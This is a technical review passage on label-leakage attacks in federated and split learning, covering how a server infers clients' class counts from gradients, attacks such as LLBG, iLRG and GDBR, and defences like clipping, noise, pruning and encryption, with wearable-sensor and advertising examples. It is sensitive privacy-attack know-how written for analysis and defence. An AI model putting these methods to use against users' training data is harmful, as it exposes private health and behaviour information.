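Both sweeps include the setting C = 1 and σ = 0.01, but the model's accuracy was 26.4% in one and 32.6% in the other, so differences of a few points between training runs mean little.

Clipping to 1 or 1.5 didn't affect the attacks, so Gat and Sharif conclude that most of the attacked gradients were already shorter than 1. Clipping to 0.5 cut LLBG's score by 25 points but didn't affect LLG or EBI. LLBG's score fell because it always subtracts 1/128 per label, even after clipping has shrunk the entries. EBI calculates its step from the entries it receives, so the step shrinks with them.

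Suppose clipping to 0.1 shrinks every entry to a seventh of its size. The dominant class's entry is then −0.07, so LLBG cancels it after nine labels instead of 63 and spreads most of the remaining labels over all 100 classes. By this arithmetic, LLBG would score about 34% without any noise, close to the measured 33.2%.

Most of LLBG's drop at C = 0.1 comes from using the wrong scale, which a better attacker could correct. The two sweeps support this. The settings C = 0.1 with σ = 0.01 and C = 1 with σ = 0.1 have the same ratio of noise to clipping norm, and so the same ε of about 284. The first gives the attacker slightly more information, because the gradient's length is 10 times σ there and less than 10 times σ in the second. LLG and EBI, which adjust to the scale, scored a little higher in the first setting, but LLBG scored 33% there and 75% in the second. If the attacker had first rescaled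 the entries to their original size, LLBG should have reached about 75% in both.

### Pruning

Gat and Sharif pruned each layer's weights and biases separately.

| Entries discarded | LLG (%) | EBI (%) | LLBG (%) | Model accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 79.0 | 99.6 | 70.6 |
| 40% | 81.5 | 76.0 | 90.9 | 70.7 |
| 80% | 78.3 | 76.0 | 83.7 | 67.8 |
| 90% | 77.5 | 76.0 | 82.6 | 64.7 |
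| 99% | 73.9 | 50.7 | 64.2 | 32.6 |

Pruning keeps the largest entries, which belong to the most common classes. When the client discards 80% of the 100 bias entries, the entries for the two large classes survive, so LLBG still counts 96 of the 128 labels correctly. The classes with one example and most of the absent ones have entries of zero, so LLBG can only guess among these roughly 80 classes, about 28 of which are in the batch. This should give a total score of about 83%, close to what Gat and Sharif measured. Discarding 99% leaves one bias entry, for the dominant class, and EBI's score falls to about 50%.

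Pruning therefore hid the rare classes fairly well but barely hid the common ones. It had seemed much more effective on handwritten digits. Gat and Sharif attribute the difference to the number of classes, and suggest that pruning works on unbalanced data only when the batch is much larger than that number.

### Removing the bias terms

LLBG and EBI can't run if the last layer has no bias terms. Gat and Sharif trained VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG19, with and without these terms, and its accuracy was about 68% in both cases. Without the biases, LLG still recovered 79% of the labels from the untrained model and 78% from the trained one, almost the same as with them. Gat and Sharif recommend removing the biases only for models trained from scratch, since deleting parameters from a trained model harms it.

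The change has no downside, but it removes little information, since the weight gradients still contain every g_c. A server that can estimate the outputs of the layer below, by running images through its own copy of the model, could divide them out of the weight gradients and then count labels with LLBG's more accurate step. The 78% is therefore only one existing attack's score against this defence, and a better attack could score higher.

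### Hiding each upload in a sum

Secure aggregation is meant to hide each client's bias gradient, but *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a malicious server can recover it from the sum. The server changes one normalisation layer, which rescales the values passing through it, so that it outputs a constant regardless of its input, with a different constant for each client. All of a client's examples then produce the same inputs to the last layer and the same probabilities, and the server knows both in advance.

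For class c, the aggregated gradient of each last-layer weight is the sum of every client's g_c multiplied by a number the server chose for that client and weight. This gives one equation per weight, plus one for the bias, with the clients' values of g_c as the unknowns. The server can solve the equations if the number of clients is at most one more than the number of inputs to the last layer. Because it also knows p̄_c exactly, it can then compute the exact counts from n_c = B(p̄_c − g_c).

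With five clients holding 1,024 examples each, the attack recovered every client's label counts with 100% accuracy on all five image datasets. In the two networks where Wang and colleagues measured the modifications, the server had to change only 128 parameters, and the resulting gradients closely resembled normal ones. A client could still detect the attack by checking the model's predictions, which would be the same for every input.

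The tests used only low levels of noise and no clipping, so they don't correspond to any finite ε. On CIFAR-10, which is similar to CIFAR-100 but has ten classes, accuracy stayed high up to σ = 0.001 but not at 0.01, the largest value tried. LLBG still worked well at 0.01 in the CIFAR-100 tests. Combining secure aggregation with noise may therefore protect against this attack better than either would alone, although the experiment doesn't show how much noise a client would need.

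### Withholding or encrypting the last layer

These attacks use the last layer's gradient, so a client could hide that gradient from the server. It can encrypt the gradient homomorphically, which lets the server add up the clients' numbers without reading them, or keep the last layers on the device and train them there. Both methods need less computation than encrypting everything, and neither adds noise.

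In *Building Gradient Bridges*, Zhang, Chow and Li (2024) designed an attack called Gradient Bridge (GDBR) to defeat these shields. It works forward from the gradient of an earlier layer to the bias gradient that the client withheld.

Take one example, and a neuron k with weights W_kj, inputs x_j and output z_k, ignoring its bias. The gradient of each weight is the slope of the loss with respect to z_k, multiplied by x_j. If the server multiplies each of these gradients by the weight itself and adds them up, it gets

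sum over j of W_kj · (∂loss/∂W_kj) = z_k · (∂loss/∂z_k).

The server knows every term on the left side, so if it can estimate z_k, it can divide the left side by that estimate to get the neuron's slope. For example, suppose a neuron has weights 0.2 and 0.1, inputs 1 and 2, and a slope of −0.5. Its output z_k is 0.4, and its weight gradients are −0.5 and −1. The left side is then 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.2, and dividing by 0.4 gives the slope, −0.5.

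In the following layer, the slopes at the inputs are weighted sums of the slopes at the outputs. The server has the weights, so it can solve for the output slopes when the layer has at least as many inputs as outputs, as is usual near the end of a classifier. It repeats this up to the class scores, where the slopes equal the bias gradient. It then computes the counts as before, from n_c = B(p̄_c − g_c), and rounds them to whole numbers that add up to B.

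The attack treats all examples in a batch as having roughly the same neuron outputs and probabilities. It estimates both from 1,000 images of the same kind, or from random noise fed into the model.

Zhang and colleagues use a stricter measure than count accuracy. They divide the number of correctly recovered labels by the number in the true and inferred lists combined, counting each match once. An attack with 80% count accuracy scores only 67% on this measure. The results below are for batches of 64.

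| Data and model | Randomly mixed batches (%) | Single-class batches (%) | Using random noise instead of real images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), LeNet | 80.7 | 86.3 | 83 |
| House numbers (SVHN), AlexNet | 85.6 | 81.7 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 84.1 | 89.6 | 85 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 89.8 | 94.3 | 85 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), ResNet50 | 95.2 | 98.8 | 92 |

The single-class column is the most convincing. A guess that divides 64 labels evenly among ten classes would score about 5% on such a batch, and at most 1% with 100 or more classes. The mixed batches are harder to judge, because an even guess would score about 74% if the labels were drawn evenly from ten classes. It would score much lower if each batch drew on only some of the classes, which is how Zhang and colleagues describe the batches they used to compare GDBR with other attacks.

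The same caution applies to the test on a small vision transformer, an image model that processes a picture as a series of patches. GDBR scored between 53% and 70% on it using real images, and between 32% and 55% using random noise. Taking several local steps per upload also weakened the attack unevenly. After four steps, it still scored at least 62% on digits, but between 10% and 26% on house numbers.

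Some of the conditions favour the attacker. GDBR divides by neuron outputs, which ReLU often sets to zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the final layers only positive starting weights, which keeps the outputs above zero. In a test on a six-layer network, ordinary starting weights lowered the scores only modestly. For the ResNet models, they also replaced a pooling layer, which averages over the image, with one that suits the attack. An honest-but-curious server could run GDBR on a model that already had this design, but changing the design for the attack goes beyond passive observation. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attack takes place early in training. This matters when the last layer's updates are encrypted, because the server no longer knows that layer's weights after the first few rounds.

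Zhang and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to the gradients that the client still shared. GDBR still worked under moderate noise but became much less accurate at a noise scale of 0.2, and pruning had a similar effect at a threshold of 0.9. ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 was the most sensitive to noise. The attack adds up many noisy products for each neuron and then divides by the neuron's estimated output, which enlarges the error when that output is small. Zhang and colleagues did not clip the gradients, so the noise gives no finite ε, and they did not measure how much the noise reduced the model's accuracy.

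### Choosing what else to encrypt

If an attacker can use an earlier layer's gradient instead of the last layer's, the client has to protect more of the gradient. Selective encryption aims to encrypt only the entries that reveal the most. *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) notes that many earlier rules for choosing these entries were heuristics or had been tried only on small models, and proposes a new measure. The paper addresses the reconstruction of training data, so success against that attack would not show that the labels are safe.

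*SelectiveShield* (2025) notes that clients with different data disagree about which entries are sensitive, but homomorphic encryption requires them all to encrypt the same entries so that the server can add them up. In *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (2025), the client encrypts the selected entries and adds Gaussian noise to the rest. With clipping, the unencrypted part could have its own local ε, calculated in the usual way from σ and the part's maximum length before noise is added. Encrypting the longest parts of the gradient would allow a smaller clipping norm for the rest, and therefore less noise for the same ε.

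*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, September 2026) describes an attack that recovers both inputs and labels from the gradient of the first layer rather than the last. The first layer must use ReLU and be fully connected, meaning that every neuron receives the whole input. If only one example in the batch activates a neuron, dividing that neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient gives the example exactly. The server then runs the recovered example through its own copy of the model and finds the label that fits the observed gradient. It subtracts the example's contribution from the gradient, which often leaves another neuron activated by only one remaining example, and repeats.

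A server that only observes an honestly trained network recovered between 94% and 100% of the images in batches of up to 128, with the correct label for each recovered image. Encrypting the last layer would not prevent this, because the attack never uses that layer's gradient. The attack does require the gradient of a single training step and a network whose first layer is fully connected. Ordinary convolutional image networks do not meet the second requirement, but many simple models for tabular data do, and the attack also recovered a complete batch of 64 on tabular data. Noise would probably disrupt the attack more than it disrupts LLBG, because an error in one recovered example carries over into every later subtraction.

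## Activity labels from wearable sensors

In the tests on digits and photographs, the researchers chose which labels went into each batch. A fitness tracker records one activity after another, so if it trains on its readings in time order, a whole batch may come from a single activity, such as running or lying down. The wearer may want to keep that activity label private.

In *Label Leakage in Federated Inertial-based Human Activity Recognition*, Bock, Hopp and colleagues (2025) ran five label attacks on human activity recognition, which uses motion sensors to work out what someone is doing. They concluded that even with both clipping and noise, an attacker could tell fairly accurately which activities a batch contained. However, they reported no baseline for this accuracy, and a guess that ignores the gradient can be about as accurate.

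### The recordings and the batches

The experiments used two sets of recordings, WEAR and Wetlab. In WEAR, 18 people did 18 kinds of exercise outdoors. *Detecting Informative Channels* (2025) reports that a smartwatch on each wrist and ankle measured acceleration 50 times a second, at ten locations and in varying weather. In Wetlab, 22 people extracted DNA from onions and tomatoes in a laboratory, with one sensor on the wrist of the dominant hand. The Wetlab activities are cutting, inverting, peeling, pestling, pipetting, pouring, stirring and transferring.

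Both datasets also have a null class, for time that belongs to none of the listed activities. Some descriptions leave it out. *WS-IMUBench* (2026), for example, counts eight classes in Wetlab. With null included, an attacker must choose among nine classes in Wetlab and 19 in WEAR. Null is very common because the sensors kept recording while people rested or moved between exercises. According to *What Egocentric Video Embeddings Encode and How to Combine Them* (2026), some teams in a recognition contest on WEAR specifically addressed the dominance of this class. A server that knows only that the data come from a wearable can therefore guess "null" and often be right.

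Bock and colleagues cut the recordings into one-second windows, each overlapping the next by half a second. A batch of 100 consecutive windows covers about 50 seconds. They filled the batches in three ways:

- **Shuffled:** windows drawn at random from everything the person recorded.
- **Time order:** consecutive windows, so that many batches contain a single class.
- **Balanced:** the same number of windows from every class, with repeats where a class had too few.

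The attacks targeted two small networks. DeepConvLSTM has four convolutional layers, two recurrent layers (which carry information from one moment to the next) and a classification layer. TinyHAR uses self-attention, has far fewer parameters, and suits devices with little computing power. Each network was either untrained or trained for 100 passes over the data of everyone except the person under attack. The results for the trained networks therefore show what a server could learn about a new user of a finished model.

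### iLRG, an attack that solves for the counts

Of the five attacks, LLG and LLG* use the last layer's weight gradients, and EBI and LLBG use its bias gradient. *Instance-wise Batch Label Restoration via Gradients in Federated Learning* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced the fifth, iLRG, which solves a set of linear equations instead of subtracting step by step as the other attacks do.

A trained model gives class c a high probability on examples of class c and a low one on the rest, so the mean probability p̄_c in the bias entry depends on the counts that the attacker is trying to find. Let q_kc be the mean probability given to class c on examples whose true class is k. Then

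g_c = −n_c/B + (n_1·q_1c + … + n_K·q_Kc)/B.

Each class has one such equation, and the counts n_1 to n_K are the unknowns. The attacker also knows that the counts add up to B. To estimate the probabilities, iLRG first approximates a typical input to the last layer for each class by dividing the class's weight gradients by its bias entry. The server can then feed this input through its own copy of the last layer. Finally, iLRG solves the equations with the pseudoinverse, which finds the best fit when no exact solution exists.

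For example, a batch of ten has eight examples of class 1 and two of class 2. The model assigns classes 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on class 1 examples, and 0.3 and 0.7 on class 2 examples. The entry for class 1 is −0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.02, and the entry for class 2 is +0.02. If s is the share of class 1, the equation becomes −0.1s + 0.3(1 − s) = −0.02, which gives s = 0.8 and the correct counts of 8 and 2. From the same two entries, EBI gives ten examples of class 1, and LLBG gives five of each class.

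The example also shows that the method amplifies small errors. Solving for s means dividing by 0.4, the sum of the model's two error probabilities (0.1 and 0.3), so an error of 0.1 in the bias entry moves the estimate by 0.25, or two and a half labels out of ten. A more accurate model makes the divisor smaller, and the same error then moves the estimate further. Bock and colleagues found iLRG the most volatile of the five attacks and left the reason open. This amplification is a plausible explanation.

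On image data, Ma and colleagues reported a presence accuracy above 99% and a count accuracy above 96% in most cases. Their attack worked on batches as large as 4,096 and on networks in which some outputs of the layer below are negative, which LLG does not handle.

### Three measures of success

Bock and colleagues took the metrics presence accuracy and count accuracy from earlier work. Their printed formula for presence accuracy divides the number of classes the attack gets wrong by the total number of classes, which gives the error rate. They treat high values as a sign of a successful attack, so they presumably calculated one minus the error rate.

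Count accuracy favours the most common class, which in these recordings is often null. The paper therefore also reports a class-averaged accuracy. This is the share of a person's windows in each class that the attack recovered over all batches, averaged over the classes so that a rare activity counts as much as null. The first preprint defined this average differently, so its figures do not match the published ones.

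Class-averaged accuracy gives rare and common classes equal weight, but it does not directly penalise false labels. An even guess, which divides the 100 labels in a batch equally among the classes, therefore finds nearly all the windows of the rare classes. Its surplus labels lower the score only by leaving too few labels for the common classes.

### Leakage without a defence

The published averages for class-averaged accuracy, in per cent, are these. "Bias" averages EBI, LLBG and iLRG, and "weight" averages LLG and LLG*.

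| Batches | Attacks | WEAR, untrained | WEAR, trained | Wetlab, untrained | Wetlab, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Bias | 48.5 | 71.2 | 37.8 | 46.7 |
| Shuffled | Weight | 19.1 | 19.1 | 25.9 | 27.1 |
| Time order | Bias | 98.6 | 80.7 | 81.7 | 70.8 |
| Time order | Weight | 27.3 | 40.3 | 25.1 | 30.8 |
| Balanced | Bias | 70.1 | 71.0 | 68.3 | 65.9 |
| Balanced | Weight | 14.3 | 15.0 | 15.7 | 15.9 |

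The time-order results are the strongest evidence of leakage. On a batch of 100 labels from a single class, guessing an even spread across classes gets five or six labels right with 19 classes and 11 or 12 with nine. Always answering "null" gives a class-averaged accuracy of 5% on WEAR and 11% on Wetlab. With trained models, the bias attacks averaged 80.7% on WEAR. EBI and LLBG each stayed above 90%, so iLRG scored at most about 62%.

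EBI assigns all B labels correctly in a single-class batch, whether or not the model is trained, because its B steps exactly cancel the one negative entry.

Wetlab leaked less than WEAR. Bock and colleagues attribute the difference to WEAR having fewer switches between activities, so more of its batches contain a single class. The Wetlab figure is also harder to judge, because if an activity lasts only five seconds, it fills about ten windows, and guessing 11 labels for every class would recover all of them.

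In shuffled batches, a server can score well without the gradient by guessing that every class has the same number of windows. Suppose null fills half of a Wetlab batch and the eight activities share the rest, with about six windows each. This even guess recovers every activity window and 11 of the 50 null windows, for a class-averaged accuracy of 91%. If each batch contains every class in its overall proportion, an even guess scores at least 75% whatever the proportions are, although random variation between batches would lower this somewhat. The bias attacks scored 46.7% on trained Wetlab models and 71.2% on WEAR, so these averages do not show that the server learned more from the gradient than it could have guessed without it.

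iLRG did better on untrained models, with about 97% on WEAR and 81% on Wetlab. EBI and LLBG must then have averaged only about 24% and 16%, given the averages in the table. EBI almost never lists a class with a positive entry, and in an untrained model that includes every activity whose share of the batch is below 1/K. When null takes up much of the batch, this applies to most of the others.

Guessing an equal number of labels for each class, without seeing the gradient, works best on balanced batches, because every class appears equally often in them. This guess gets at least 95 of 100 labels right on WEAR and 99 on Wetlab. The bias attacks scored lower, between 66% and 71%, so their scores do not support the conclusion that balanced batches leak more than shuffled ones.

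The weight attacks did poorly almost everywhere. On trained WEAR models with data in time order, their scores averaged 40%, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across people. DeepConvLSTM's recurrent layers can produce negative outputs, which violate the assumption LLG uses to identify classes from gradient signs. The poor scores may therefore be due more to the attack than to a lack of information in the weight gradients.

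Bock and colleagues also let clients take several local steps before uploading. With an untrained DeepConvLSTM on Wetlab, splitting 100 windows over two or five steps changed how accurately EBI and LLBG counted labels by less than two percentage points. With 500 windows, accuracy fell by up to about six points, and it fell most when the windows were in time order. People are more likely to change activity during 500 windows, which cover just over four minutes, than during 100. Taking several steps protected trained models better, especially with balanced batches, but Bock and colleagues concluded that the overall risk was similar.

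### Noise and clipping on the last layer

They then tested three defences on single-step uploads: Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, clipping to a norm of 0.1, and the two together. They applied each defence only to the last layer's gradient, which all five attacks use.

Clipping alone gave little protection, except against iLRG. It should not affect EBI, because EBI's step shrinks with the gradient entries. iLRG combines those entries with probabilities that clipping does not shrink, so its equations no longer match the clipped gradient.

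LLBG's resistance is more surprising. In Gat and Sharif's photograph tests, clipping to the same norm cut its score to 33%, because its step stayed fixed at 1/B. With that fixed step, LLBG should recover at most about 21 of 100 labels from a clipped single-class batch in Wetlab. The true class's gradient entry is at most 0.1 below zero, so assigning ten labels to that class cancels the entry, and the attack spreads the other 90 over all nine classes. A fixed step would also work poorly on a confident trained model, whose gradient entries are already small. The version of LLBG in these experiments therefore probably adjusted its step to the gradient it received.

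Noise alone reduced count accuracy for all three kinds of batch. For batches in time order, however, the class-averaged accuracy of EBI and LLBG stayed above 70% on untrained models and above 60% on trained ones, compared with 5% or 11% for always answering "null". An unclipped single-class batch can produce a bias entry several times larger than the noise, so the server can often identify the activity.

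Only clipping and noise together worked well on data in time order. After clipping, no gradient entry can be larger than 0.1, which is also the standard deviation of the noise. Bock and colleagues call the combination a meaningful defence against the bias attacks, but warn that presence accuracy still exceeded 50% for every attack and reached 80% for iLRG on Wetlab. They conclude that an attacker can still tell which classes are present with relatively high accuracy, and that less frequent activities in particular need stronger protection.

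### What 80% presence accuracy means

A score of 50% is no better than tossing a coin for each class. The 80% is less worrying than it looks when compared with the score of an attacker who ignores the upload and always answers that the batch contains only the null class.

| What the batch contains | Correct on Wetlab (9 classes) | Correct on WEAR (19 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Only null | 9 (100%) | 19 (100%) |
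| One activity | 7 (78%) | 17 (89%) |
| Null and one activity | 8 (89%) | 18 (95%) |
| Null and two activities | 7 (78%) | 17 (89%) |
| Null and three activities | 6 (67%) | 16 (84%) |
| Two activities, no null | 6 (67%) | 16 (84%) |

For a Wetlab batch with a single activity, the fixed answer that only null is present is wrong about null and that activity, but right about the other seven classes. If every batch held a single class and one in ten were null, this answer would average 80% accuracy, the same as iLRG. If more were null, it would beat iLRG. Batches that mix several activities lower its accuracy, and they are more common in Wetlab than in WEAR, so the exact value depends on how often people switched tasks. iLRG's 80% is at most weak evidence that the server learned which activities were present.

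Matching the fixed answer's score doesn't prove that the defence worked, either. An attack could always find the true activity but also list two that are absent. On a single-activity batch, its presence accuracy would be seven out of nine, the same as that of the useless fixed answer. Yet the attack would have narrowed nine possibilities to three, which could matter a great deal if one of them is an illness.

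A better test would measure how often the server can name the main activity in a batch, and compare this with always naming the most common one. Paul and colleagues (2026) take this approach to leakage from motion sensors. They measure how much better than chance an adversary can infer a private fact, using metrics that include Bayes vulnerability, the probability that the adversary's best single guess is correct. When a device released only coarse yes-or-no signals, an adversary with no context could identify which of seven activities was taking place about 30–35% of the time, compared with 14% for a uniform guess.

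The class-averaged results would be more informative than presence accuracy for the combined defence, at least for single-class batches. Bock and colleagues describe these results as a clear improvement and show them for LLBG in charts of true against inferred classes, but they give no figure in the text to compare with the 60% for noise alone.

### Why this is not local differential privacy

Bock and colleagues call clipping and noise "Local Differential Privacy methods", but they did not calculate a privacy budget. They explain that they attacked single batches and did not run a complete training process. A single upload can still have a budget, and the combined setting has both numbers needed to calculate it.

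When σ and C are both 0.1, their ratio is 1. If the client sent only the last layer's gradient, one upload would have an ε of about 10 at δ = 0.00001, and the best possible test could tell two worst-case batches apart 84% of the time. A device that uploads every 100 windows sends about 72 updates an hour, so ε would be about 215 for anything that lasts the whole hour.

The actual upload has no such guarantee, because the client sends the gradients of all the other layers without noise. Two different batches generally give different gradients in those layers, so an upload that is possible with one batch can be impossible with the other. No finite ε allows this to happen with more than a tiny probability. A server may also be able to exploit the unprotected gradients in practice. GDBR, an attack that Zhang and colleagues designed for cases where the last layer is hidden, calculates the missing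 bias gradient from an earlier one. They tested it on image networks, so it might need adapting to recurrent layers, but a server that used it would not need the noisy last layer.

Bock and colleagues report that clipping and noise on the last layer alone did not reduce the prediction accuracy of trained models, although they left the figures to their code repository. In Gat and Sharif's tests, by contrast, noise of the same size with C = 1 left a photograph classifier no better than chance. The tasks and models differ, but a likely reason for the gap is that most of the activity network still received exact gradients. Leaving those gradients exact also removed the formal privacy guarantee, so the result does not show that local differential privacy has little effect on accuracy for wearables.

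### How to fill the batches

Bock and colleagues consider devices that upload continuously, such as fitness trackers, smart-home sensors and health monitors, most at risk. These devices often send an update right after a short recording, which may contain a single activity. The researchers recommend that a device wait until it has collected enough varied data, ideally covering all or most activities, and then shuffle it. If a system must train in time order, or on unbalanced data with few classes, they consider both clipping and noise mandatory. They also suggest leaving out the bias terms, although the weight gradients still carry the same label information.

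Waiting and shuffling is sound advice for hiding what someone was doing at a particular moment. If every batch contains nearly every activity, learning that one included running reveals little. But shuffling does not hide how much time the wearer spends on each activity, so it would do little for someone who wants to hide long periods of inactivity. A shuffled batch is a random sample of everything recorded, so its label counts estimate the share of time spent on each activity, and a server that collects many batches can estimate those shares more precisely.

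Balanced batches would hide the proportions of the wearer's activities, since every class that the device has recorded appears equally often. Bock and colleagues advise against full balance because the attacks scored well on such batches, but simply guessing that all recorded classes were equally common would have scored higher. Balanced batches would still reveal which activities the wearer has recorded. Waiting for more data does not remove this leak, because someone who never runs will never record a running window.

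## Why rare classes can stay exposed

Bock and colleagues warned that less frequent activities need stronger protection. A class can be less frequent overall, so the model has seen few examples of it, or less frequent in a batch, so it makes up a small share of one upload. Being rare in a batch helps protect a class, because noise easily hides two examples in a batch of 100. But a class that is rare overall can stay exposed. If the model has learned it poorly and it fills a whole batch, its gradient is unusually large and can stand out from the same noise.

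### Signal and noise in one upload

Gat and Sharif approximate the bias gradient entry for class c as −(n_c/B)(1 − v_c), where n_c/B is the class's share of the batch and v_c is the model's mean confidence. The noise is equally strong for every class, so an attacker can detect a class when its share and the model's remaining error, 1 − v_c, are both large.

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the client doesn't clip. Two examples in a batch of 100 move the entry by at most 0.02, a fifth of σ, and they move it that far only if the model gives the right class no probability. Even if the server had the entry's exact value without those two examples, and they were equally likely to be present or absent, it could guess correctly only 54% of the time.

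In a single-class batch the share is 1, and the formula is exact if v is the mean probability the model assigns to the right class over that batch. The entry is −0.7, or seven times the noise, for a poorly learned activity with v = 0.3, and −0.05, or half the noise, for a well-learned one with v = 0.95.

The table shows how often a server would identify the right activity by picking the lowest bias entry in one upload. The rates are calculated for nine classes, as in the Wetlab recordings, and a model that spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other eight. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. In the last column, the client clips the bias gradient to a length of 0.1 before adding the noise.

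| Mean confidence v | Bias entry of the true class | Noise only, σ = 0.1 | Clipping to 0.1, then noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.05 | 23% | 23% |
| 0.7 | −0.30 | 95% | 38% |
| 0.3 | −0.70 | nearly 100% | 38% |

A class that is rare overall will often be in the bottom row, because the model has had few examples of it to learn from. However, a rare activity may be easy to recognise if its movement is distinctive, and a common one may be hard if it resembles several others. At the start of training the model recognises nothing well, so any activity that fills a batch is exposed.

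Some training methods also enlarge the gradients of rare classes on purpose. A weighted loss counts each mistake on a rare class several times so the model doesn't neglect the class. Bock and colleagues chose not to use one and warn that it could make rare classes easier to detect. With a weight of five, the two examples in the batch of 100 would move their entry by up to about 0.1, the same size as the noise.

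### What clipping adds

An attacker can still infer the activity if the gradient is only clipped, because clipping preserves signs. With v = 0.3, clipping the bias gradient to a norm of 0.1 shrinks the true class's entry from −0.70 to −0.094, but that entry is still the only negative one.

When the client then adds noise of 0.1, the true class's entry is slightly smaller than the noise. The server's success falls from nearly 100% to 38%, which is still more than three times the rate of random guessing. Clipping and noise together therefore hide the activity much better than noise alone, but not completely. Clipping adds no protection for the well-learned activity, because its gradient was already shorter than 0.1.

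These figures depend on what the client clips. Bock and colleagues clipped the last layer's gradient to 0.1, but they don't state whether they clipped its weights and biases as one vector or separately. If they clipped them separately, the 38% applies to the biases, and a server that also used the weights could reach about 53% if it could estimate the outputs of the layer below. Separate clipping also weakens the formal guarantee for the last layer, because two pieces of length 0.1 have a combined length of 0.14. For one upload, ε would be about 15, compared with 10 for joint clipping.

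Joint clipping shrinks the bias entries much further, because the weights account for most of the gradient's length. If the layer below has 100 outputs of 0.5 each, the whole last-layer gradient is about 5.1 times as long as its bias part, and clipping it to 0.1 leaves a bias entry of only −0.018. Picking the lowest noisy entry then identifies the activity about 15% of the time, little better than chance.

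However, the weight gradients still contain the information. A server that can estimate the outputs of the layer below can multiply each noisy weight gradient by the corresponding output, then sum these products and the bias entry for each class, which brings the success rate back to 38%. EBI and LLBG use only the bias entries, so under joint clipping they would appear much weaker than an attack the server could carry out.

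### Repeated uploads

A wearer who runs for half an hour sends many uploads about running. The server can average them to reduce the noise. If the client clips the biases separately, the 38% for a poorly learned activity rises to 79% when the server averages five uploads and 95% when it averages ten. Ten uploads take just over eight minutes, at about 50 seconds each.

With joint clipping, a server that reads only the biases needs about 26 times as many uploads, or roughly three and a half hours of the same activity. If it also uses the weights, ten uploads are again enough. These calculations assume that the server knows which uploads to average, which is realistic when an activity continues without a break.

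Repetition also exposes a class that is always rare in the batch. Suppose the client doesn't clip, and every batch of 100 contains two examples of a class that the model has not learned at all. After 100 uploads, the noise in the average is 0.01, and the server can tell whether the class is present 84% of the time, compared with 54% after one upload. The server would need a good estimate of the probability that the model gives this class on other examples, because averaging doesn't reduce the error in that estimate.

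*PPA*, a 2023 conference paper by Zhou, Gao and colleagues, describes another way to infer a client's most or least common class. The server takes the model a client uploads and trains it further on a few examples of one class at a time. If the client had few examples of a class, the model has learned less about it, so this training changes the parameters more. The server measures the change for each class and feeds the measurements to a classifier, which guesses the class. The server has trained this classifier beforehand on models whose training data it knows.

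The attack identified the right class 90% of the time on handwritten digits and 98% on CIFAR-10. It identified shoppers' most-ordered kind of product 78% of the time and the most frequent facial expression in users' selfies 88%. The shopping and selfie results concern common classes, so they are weaker evidence about rare ones. The attack also requires an active server, which chooses which clients' models to combine before sending the result back to its target. Zhou and colleagues report that differential privacy reduced the attack's accuracy somewhat but noticeably harmed the shared model.

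### When every example gets its own gradient

A client that averages over a mixed batch can hide a few rare examples among many common ones, but some systems don't average at all. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a media platform that shows a company's advertisements. The platform knows what each user watches, and the advertiser knows who bought the product. Together they want to predict who will buy.

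The two companies match their records of the same users, then split one neural network. The platform runs the lower layers on its own data and sends the outputs to the advertiser. The advertiser runs the remaining layers, compares the prediction with the label, and returns a gradient so that the platform can train its part. This is split learning, a form of vertical federated learning, in which the parties hold different information about the same people. Here the platform, rather than a central server, might infer the labels.

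The platform receives a separate gradient for each user and knows whom it belongs to. If p is the predicted probability of a purchase, and y is 1 for a buyer and 0 for anyone else, that gradient is

g = (p − y) · ∇h,

where ∇h gives the slopes of the advertiser's score with respect to the platform's outputs. Suppose purchases are rare and the model predicts p = 0.02 for everyone. The factor p − y is −0.98 for a buyer and 0.02 for a non-buyer. If ∇h is equally long for both, the buyer's gradient is 49 times as long. The platform only has to sort the gradients by length.

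This difference arises because purchases are rare. If half of all users bought the product and the model predicted 0.5 for everyone, the factors would be −0.5 and 0.5. These are equal in size, so gradient length would not show who bought the product.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on Criteo, a dataset of online advertisements with millions of examples. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen buyer has a longer gradient than a randomly chosen non-buyer. An AUC of 0.5 means that gradient length is useless for telling the two groups apart, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. Unlike accuracy, the AUC can't be raised by answering "no purchase" every time. The AUC was consistently above 0.9 at the checkpoints they examined in the first 500 training steps.

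Even with a high AUC, most of the users the platform flags as buyers may be non-buyers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users bought something, and the gradient lengths follow two bell curves with an AUC of 0.9. If the platform sets its threshold so that it flags 10% of the non-buyers, it flags 98 non-buyers and about 14 buyers. A flagged user then has about a 13% chance of being a buyer, compared with 2% for a user picked at random. With an AUC close to 1, nearly all the flagged users could be buyers.

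The gradient's direction reveals even more. Because p − y is negative for buyers and positive for everyone else, the two groups' gradients point in roughly opposite directions. Even if the platform doesn't know which direction means "bought", it can guess that the smaller group contains the buyers. Li and colleagues note that the same reasoning works for disease prediction, since most diseases affect far fewer than half the population. When they gave the attacker one buyer's gradient for comparison, direction separated the groups perfectly at the checkpoints they examined on Criteo.

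Clipping can make gradients equally long, but it doesn't change their direction. If ∇h has length 1 in the example above, clipping every gradient to 0.02 gives buyers' and non-buyers' gradients the same length. The platform can still separate the two groups because their gradients point in opposite directions.

### Noise shaped to the gradients

When Li and colleagues compared ways of adding noise, they found that ordinary Gaussian noise, which is equally strong in every direction, protected poorly against the direction attack. On ISIC, a set of skin images for predicting cancer, the attack's AUC stayed above 0.9 even when the noise's average squared length was more than 20 times the squared length of the longest gradient in the batch.

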